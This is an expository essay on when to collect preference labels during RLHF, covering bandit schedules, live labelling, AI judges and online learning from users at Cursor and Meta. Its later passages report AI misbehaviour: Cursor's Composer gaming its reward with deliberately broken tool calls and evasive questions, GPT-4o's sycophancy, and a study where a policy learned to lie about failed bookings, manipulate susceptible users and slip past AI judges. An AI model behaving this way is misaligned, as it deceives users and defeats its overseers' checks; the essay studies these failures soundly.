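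One reason to keep asking for preferences as the policy improves is that the most informative comparisons change. Once a robot walks well, comparing two good strides is more informative than comparing a good stride with a fall, because the labeller's answer to the latter is predictable. But a labeller can compare good strides only after the policy, or some other source, has produced them. Labels on current behaviour therefore help most when rewards vary widely, the policy has moved well beyond its starting point, and no examples of good behaviour are available in advance.

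Online collection does not bring this benefit automatically. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* states that the guarantees of all existing online algorithms for language models still require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The difficulty is greatest where preferences are very one-sided, as with questions that have an objectively correct answer. The paper proposes an online algorithm, SE-POPO, to avoid this growth. Its guarantee depends on a suitable exploration rule as well as a continuing supply of labels.

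The calculation also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labeller's answers as accurately on close pairs as on easy ones. *PB²* warns that people may answer carelessly when they can barely see a difference, in which case the pairs the calculation rates as most informative may be among the least informative in practice. The best pairs to show a person are probably close in quality but visibly different.

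### How much a second round helps

Some schedules use earlier answers to choose later questions without asking all the time. Theorists often study them as dueling bandits, a simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and receives a noisy preference between them. The problem has no states, and the learner can try any option at any time.

A learner might have 1,600 queries to find the best of 16 possible behaviours. Two are good and very close, and the labeller prefers the better one 55% of the time. The other 14 lose to either of these about 80% of the time. If the learner spreads its queries evenly over the 120 possible pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, it will choose the worse of the two good behaviours about one time in five.

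If the learner instead spreads 800 queries evenly, drops the 14 behaviours that are clearly worse, and uses the other 800 to compare the remaining two, it will choose wrongly only about one time in 500. The total is still 1,600 queries, and the improvement comes from looking at the answers once, halfway through. Choosing every query based on the previous answer could add very little, because hardly any error remains.

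The example favours two rounds because the first one cleanly separates the good behaviours. With many behaviours at every level of quality, the learner would need more rounds to narrow them down. If it could drop half the candidates each round, ten rounds would be enough for about 1,000 behaviours.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) extends such ideas to tasks with states, where the agent has to reach a situation before anyone can compare what it does there. The paper's basic algorithm asks about one pair of trajectories per round. It fits a reward model to the labels so far, draws a random reward from those that are plausible given the labels, and trains a policy for that reward. The labeller then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. Where the reward is still uncertain, the draws vary widely,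 and so do the policies.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' improved algorithm collects trajectory pairs in batches, so several people can answer comparisons at the same time. It selects informative comparisons with a rule loosely similar to Zhan and colleagues', and it updates only when it has learned enough to make an update worthwhile. For example, a learner that refits only when its number of labels has doubled needs ten refits to go from 10 labels to 10,240. In experiments, the batched algorithm performed about as well as the basic one with significantly fewer queries. That reduction reflects both the batching and the better choice of comparisons, so it doesn't measure the effect of batching alone, but it does suggest that a learner can adapt to the answers without asking a question in every round.

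### Mistakes on the way and the policy at the end

The best schedule also depends on how success is measured. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use two measures. The first, cumulative regret, adds up how far the policies fall short of the best one in every round of learning. If the two policies compared in a round fall short by 0.5 and 0.3, that round adds their average, 0.4. The second is the shortfall of the policy the algorithm returns at the end.

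For the first measure, they prove that cumulative regret over T rounds grows at most roughly as

√(κ d³ T)

if one ignores logarithms. Four times as many rounds then at most double this limit, so the limit on the average mistake per round halves. But they point out that low cumulative regret does not guarantee that the last policy is good. Their algorithm therefore has two variants. To keep regret low, it draws random rewards around its best current estimate, so most of the policies it tries are reasonable. To find a good final policy, it ignores that estimate when drawing rewards and tries policies that may be poor but informative.

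The simplest schedule in bandit theory, explore-then-commit, shows how many rounds are useful when mistakes on the way are costly. The learner compares the options for a fixed time and then uses the winner for good. Suppose that it will use one of two behaviours a million times, and that the worse one costs an unknown amount per use, up to 1. After n comparisons, it can reliably notice a cost of about 1/√n. Leaving out constant factors, the total cost of mistakes in the worst case is

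n + 1,000,000 / √n

where the first term is the cost of comparing and the second is the cost of committing to the wrong behaviour. The sum is smallest, at about 19,000, if the learner commits after some 6,300 comparisons.

With two rounds, the learner can commit early if the difference is large and otherwise go on comparing. The cost becomes

n₁ + n₂ / √n₁ + 1,000,000 / √n₂

because any difference that survived the first round costs at most about 1/√n₁ per use. The table gives the lowest values of such formulas.

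| Rounds of comparison before committing | Approximate worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| One | 18,900 |
| Two | 7,000 |
| Three | 4,900 |
| Continuous updating | 2,000 |

A second round removes about 70% of the extra loss from comparing in a single round, and a third round brings the reduction to about 83%. The number of queries isn't fixed here. In the two-round plan, the learner makes about 1,000 comparisons, then up to 63,000 more if the first round has no clear winner. The table therefore measures the loss from mistakes, while the example with 16 behaviours measures how well a learner uses a limited number of labels.

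A simulated robot's fall during training wastes only a little computing time, so the final policy is all that matters. It is then reasonable to explore widely first and ask for preferences later. Agnihotri and colleagues take this view and combine an existing set of preferences with online exploration aimed purely at identifying the best policy. But when a chatbot learns from its own customers, they receive every poor answer it tries, so its developer has good reason to update often and avoid long periods of exploration, even if this doesn't improve the final policy.

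Neither measure quite matches Cho and colleagues' claim that a policy keeps improving. A policy that starts slowly can improve until the last step and still do badly on both measures. A policy can also have low regret if it learns fast and then stops improving.

### What changes with neural networks

The guarantees of Zhan and colleagues and of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In that setting, the best fit depends on which labels the learner has, not on their order. But a neural network learns its own features from the labels and can end up with a different reward model if the same labels arrive in a different order. Because the guarantees assume that every refit finds the best weights, they don't account for overfitting to early feedback, which Heo and colleagues try to fix with resets.

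Knowing the features in advance also makes it possible to measure how well the comparisons cover them. Before asking anything, the planner of Zhan and colleagues can calculate that nobody has compared behaviours of different heights. A neural reward model has no list of known features to check. If it is trained on Pong clips in which no point is won, it may never form a feature for winning points. Neither a calculation based on its existing features nor disagreement within an ensemble is then likely to reveal the gap.

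The exploration that Zhan and colleagues require is just as demanding. Their agent must learn to predict the results of every policy it might follow, which is realistic for a small maze but not for a four-legged robot with a 12-dimensional action. For language models, the result of writing a token is known, because the token is just added to the text, but no planner can search all possible responses for the most informative pair. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that finding the policies that maximise this kind of uncertainty is computationally intractable even in small environments, so they draw rewards at random.

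Their own algorithm instead assumes a training procedure that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives. In practice, they suggest using SAC or PPO, another widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Neither is guaranteed to find such a policy when it trains a neural network, and the result depends on where training starts, as it did for the overoptimized policies of Wolf and colleagues. A proof that assumes each round finds a nearly optimal policy wherever training starts leaves out lasting damage from earlier rounds, so a designer cannot use it to determine how long a real policy can safely train between batches.

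## Who answers the queries, and what continuous asking costs

A query budget fixes how many questions labellers answer, but not when they must answer them. With front-loaded collection, they can finish before training begins. With continuous collection, they must be available whenever the policy produces something new to compare, answer before the policy changes much, and apply the same standard throughout. The developer also has to catch careless answers before the next update uses them. Simulated labellers meet most of these demands automatically, so experiments that use them don't show how hard the demands are to meet with human labellers.

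### Live labelling with people

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train a language model on preferences that people gave during training. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Freelancers working through the labelling company Scale AI read a passage with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best.

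Each run lasted two million episodes, with one response per episode. The team collected N₀ labels before training and N in total. Before episode n, the system needed at least

N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²]

labels. Halfway through, the expression in square brackets is 0.75, so three quarters of the labels due during training had to be in by then. If the freelancers fell behind, training paused. To keep them supplied with work, the system aimed to have at least 1,000 queries waiting, so some of the responses they compared came from a slightly older policy.

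Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies using only labels for the starting model's responses. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 of these labels worked about as well as 5,000 live labels, which are collected during training. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the policy trained with live labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The difference is uncertain because runs varied a lot. For instance, on Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 live labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

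Even so, the team decided against live labelling for future work. Collecting labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy had become one system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. It was also hard to improve one part while the others kept changing.

Quality control was the other problem. To find poor workers, Scale mixed in questions whose answers trusted labellers had already agreed on. By the time Scale caught a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of their answers. The test questions also came from the original language model, so they looked less and less like the real questions as the policy changed.

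The freelancers' labels often didn't match what the researchers wanted. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two freelancers 46%, but a researcher and a freelancer agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some freelancers mainly checked whether a summary copied the original, which is a fast way to judge accuracy. The policies trained on 60,000 live labels learned to copy whole sentences, and the freelancers preferred their Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers blame live collection for their failure to catch the problem, but they used the same fast labelling service for the other runs, so the experiment doesn't show that slower batches would have helped them catch it.

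A bug reversed the sign of the reward in one training run. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else. More labels could not have helped, because the code reversed each one. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem when it had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt the production line.

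Ziegler and colleagues recommended periodic collection in batches instead. A batch can take days, which leaves time to check it. Anthropic's weekly rounds followed this pattern. So did Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which used 14 weekly batches and more than a million comparisons.

Batches don't stop labellers' standards from drifting. In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated responses from 1 to 10, and their ratings shifted as they got used to the changing policy. Comparisons reduce this problem because the labeller judges all the options at the same time, which is also why Pref-GUIDE turned ratings into preferences.

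### The same budget on three calendars

Suppose a developer has a 100-hour training run and 12,000 queries, each of which takes a labeller one minute. Ten labellers work from nine to five, seven days a week. After each round of queries, a supervisor needs four office hours to check the answers.

With front-loaded collection, the labellers finish at one o'clock on the third day and the supervisor at five. Training then runs without a break until nine in the evening on the seventh day.

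When queries are collected in five rounds of 2,400, the labellers need four hours for each round. A round that starts at nine in the morning pauses training for eight hours, but one that starts at one in the afternoon pauses it for 24 hours because the supervisor cannot check the answers until the next morning. Training ends at one o'clock on the eighth day.

Continuous collection needs 120 new labels for each hour of training, so labellers have to work in shifts around the clock. If training pauses for each batch, ten labellers finish it in 12 minutes and then sit idle for an hour. If training continues on earlier labels while people answer, two labellers per shift can just keep up.

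| Schedule | Labeller hours on duty | Hours training waits | Hours from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loaded | 200 | 56 | 156 |
| Periodic, five rounds | 200 | 72 | 172 |
| Continuous, policy waits for each batch | 1,200 | 20 | 120 |
| Continuous, policy does not wait | 200 | 1 | 101 |

Answering takes 200 hours in every case. Continuous collection can finish first, and it need not cost more if labellers are willing to work through the night, but nobody checks its labels. A four-hour check on every batch, also around the clock, would hardly lengthen the run, but the labels would then reflect the policy as it was five or six hours earlier. Whether that delay matters depends on how fast the policy changes. Collecting labels in five rounds takes only 16 hours longer than asking everything at once, which helps explain why developers who rely on paid labellers tend to choose batches.

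### Asking another model

Much of this waiting disappears if the labeller is another AI model, which answers at any hour and costs much less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person, excluding the cost of training the annotators. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a human label now costs from about $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than one cent. The 12,000 queries in the example would cost at least $12,000 with people and less than $120 with a model. At such prices, a developer can have a model label every new pair, as Guo and colleagues did.

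How well these labels match people's depends on the question. Researchers often measure the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge and human annotators agreed in 86.7% of cases on whether a chatbot's response broke a written rule. If chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, kappa is 0.71, close to the kappa of 0.76 between two people.

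Judges do even better when the question has a correct answer, as in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), where they decided whether two database entries describe the same thing. They do worse on matters of judgement, such as assessing the proposed design changes in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026). GPT-5.4 was too generous in that study until the researchers added one sentence telling it to be conservative, which raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models and experts stated which of two research plans they preferred.

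| Question | AI labeller | Kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two entries match? | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Does a response break a rule? | The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Is a design change good? | GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Is a design change good? | GPT-5.4, told to be conservative | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Which research plan is better? | Majority of three models | 0.30 | – |
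| Which research plan is better? | Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.08 | – |

The tasks in this table differ too much to rank the models by them, and the research-plan test used only 100 samples. But choosing between plans is the task most like a preference query, and Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts there only half the time. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.5 did on the design task.

Low agreement would be a smaller problem if the errors were random. If nine people each have a 75% chance of picking the better response, independently of one another, their majority is right 95% of the time. Asking one model nine times helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the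 rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels.

Formatting is an example of such a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold type. Two human annotators judged 30 pairs and agreed on only 53% of them, barely more than chance. Four of five AI judges chose the formatted version almost every time, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Two annotators are too few to show what most readers like, but these two did not share the judges' strong preference.

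Suppose a judge picks the formatted version 90% of the time, while people pick it half the time. The statistical error in measuring the judge's preference is about three percentage points with 100 labels and about 0.3 with 10,000. In both cases, the judge still favors the formatted version 40 percentage points more often than people do. In Bradley–Terry terms, a policy trained on the judge's answers learns that formatting adds 2.2 points to the score, although people's choices imply that it adds nothing.

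Continuous querying can't correct a fixed AI labeller's bias towards bullet points, because the labeller will also approve of the new responses as the policy adds more bullet points. New queries do correct a reward model that mispredicts the labeller's preferences on new behaviour. But the labeller's own errors last for as long as it stays in use, and the policy can learn to exploit them at any point in the run.

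A developer can combine judges whose errors differ. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence that a panel of small models from different families can match human judgments better than one large model. Switching to a better labeller during the run also helps, although its answers may conflict with the old labels. Either way, the developer needs some new human answers to know whether the labels have improved.

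### Learning from users after release

A product with many users supplies continuous feedback without the need to hire labellers. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses this feedback to train its own models, including Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the training signal is whether the user accepts a suggestion.

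In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy does best by making a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%. The actual reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The policy update assumes that the suggestions came from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to get the data for the next update. Each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The method uses users' actual responses to suggestions, so it doesn't need a reward model to predict what they would accept.

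The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept a 28% higher share of them. If the number of opportunities was the same, users accept about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain is therefore fewer interruptions rather than a greater number of useful edits.

Cursor does something similar with Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model. Nobody checks every reaction, but Cursor tests the updated model for serious regressions before releasing it.

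After this training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The figures also describe an older product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5.

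Composer also learned to exploit its reward system. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Continued feedback had helped to teach Composer both tricks, and engineers had to notice them and correct the training to stop them.

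Short delays may also become harder to maintain. Users now usually react to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Users would then provide fewer signals, but each would concern a finished piece of work.

Meta's updates are much slower. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came out between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Meta collected data periodically across this series of models. For each version, it gathered new conversations and labels, refitted its reward models and trained a new chat model.

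Unlike Cursor, Meta mainly trained on paired preferences. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and Meta trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on their choices. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Meta then measured engagement in seven-day A/B tests. "Breadth" reflects how regularly people used the characters during the week, and "depth" reflects how much those people used them. Seven of the eight released versions improved on the baseline. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Both metrics measure use, and a person may chat for longer because a character is good company, because it flatters them or because it takes a long time to get to the point.

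The reward model fitted to user conversations scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but the model fitted to conversations with internal testers did so only 43.7% of the time. Breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this failure to overoptimization and now aim to keep such win rates below 65%.

Nie and colleagues' tests of older reward models are the most direct evidence here that preference labels from real people go out of date. A model fitted to labels up to 23 September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of choices about existing conversations in that batch, but only 56% to 58% in the three batches from October to December. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50% or 51%, which is no better than guessing. Each time the researchers added a new batch to the training data,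 accuracy on existing conversations from that batch returned to at least 72%, so the later pairs were not simply too close to call. Part of the recovery may come from learning the new batch's topics and annotators, as well as the new policy's behaviour.

The old labels remained useful too. The newest reward model predicted the September choices at least as well as the September model did, which Nie and colleagues credit to changing their annotation guidelines as little as possible. They also found that one annotator per pair was enough for training, but that they could tell whether a reward model had improved only from pairs on which three annotators agreed. A team that keeps asking can therefore collect one label per pair for training, but still needs several per pair to evaluate its reward models.

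One A/B test isolates the effect of recent data more cleanly. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from earlier ones. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, a sizeable gain that comes from new prompts rather than new labels.

Neither company reports a run in which it collected the same amount of feedback at the start, froze what it had learned and kept training, so it is unknown how much of the improvement a front-loaded version would have achieved, or whether it would have stalled. Meta also changed other things between versions. Version 9, for example, added images that users could request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates don't account for all of the growth in use.

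### When the policy learns to please

A user may click thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it is flattering, and the click doesn't show which. If flattering answers win approval slightly more often, training on those clicks makes them slightly more common. The next round of feedback covers more flattering answers, and the process repeats. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as pursuing human approval single-mindedly, often through flattering or agreeable responses.

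OpenAI released an update of this kind to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model began to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

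OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Automated tests looked good, and the users in a small A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said that it will block a launch over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

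The GPT-4o update shows that asking more users can give more support to the wrong answer. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". You can't tell from a person's reaction to one answer whether months of such answers are good for them. Because this was one of a series of separate updates, it doesn't show what a continuous schedule would have done.

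Meta saw the same danger in its own data. Its users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, but often gave none after a useful clarifying question. Nie and colleagues therefore concluded that these signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the process under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the policy talked to these users and learned from their simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the updated policy was used in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

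In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy scenario, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded such encouragement.

The policy learned to do this selectively, even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, because targeting those users raises overall approval. Suppose that 98% of users approve of honest advice 60% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time, while the other 2% approve 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. Giving everyone honest advice gets 59.4% approval, and giving everyone encouragement gets 21.4%. Giving honest advice to the majority and encouragement to the rest gets 60.6%,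 which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing safety training into each round and by using AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. Neither worked reliably. The judges helped somewhat more, but in some cases the policy learned subtler manipulation that the judges didn't catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem.

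The study's main limitation is that its users are simulated. The researchers built the susceptible ones to reward harmful answers, and they call one of their other scenarios unrealistic. The study therefore shows what a policy learns if some people give such feedback, but it doesn't estimate how many people do. It also doesn't include a run trained on a single fixed set of feedback, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from collecting feedback repeatedly.

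Labels collected in advance can carry the same bias. If the first labellers preferred answers that agreed with them, a reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and the policy can learn to flatter without any further approval from people. That policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but it can't change the labels. A policy that keeps receiving feedback can also influence the people who give it. If it persuades a user that a bad answer is good, the user's approval becomes new training data.

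A fixed set of labels can't correct later faults either. If the policy begins to lie about failed bookings long after the last query, no new label will count against the lie. Continued feedback can correct the lie only if whoever gives the feedback can see the error. In the experiment, the users couldn't see it, so further rounds of feedback rewarded the lie. A labeller who could read the booking tool's error message would have had reason to mark the answer down.
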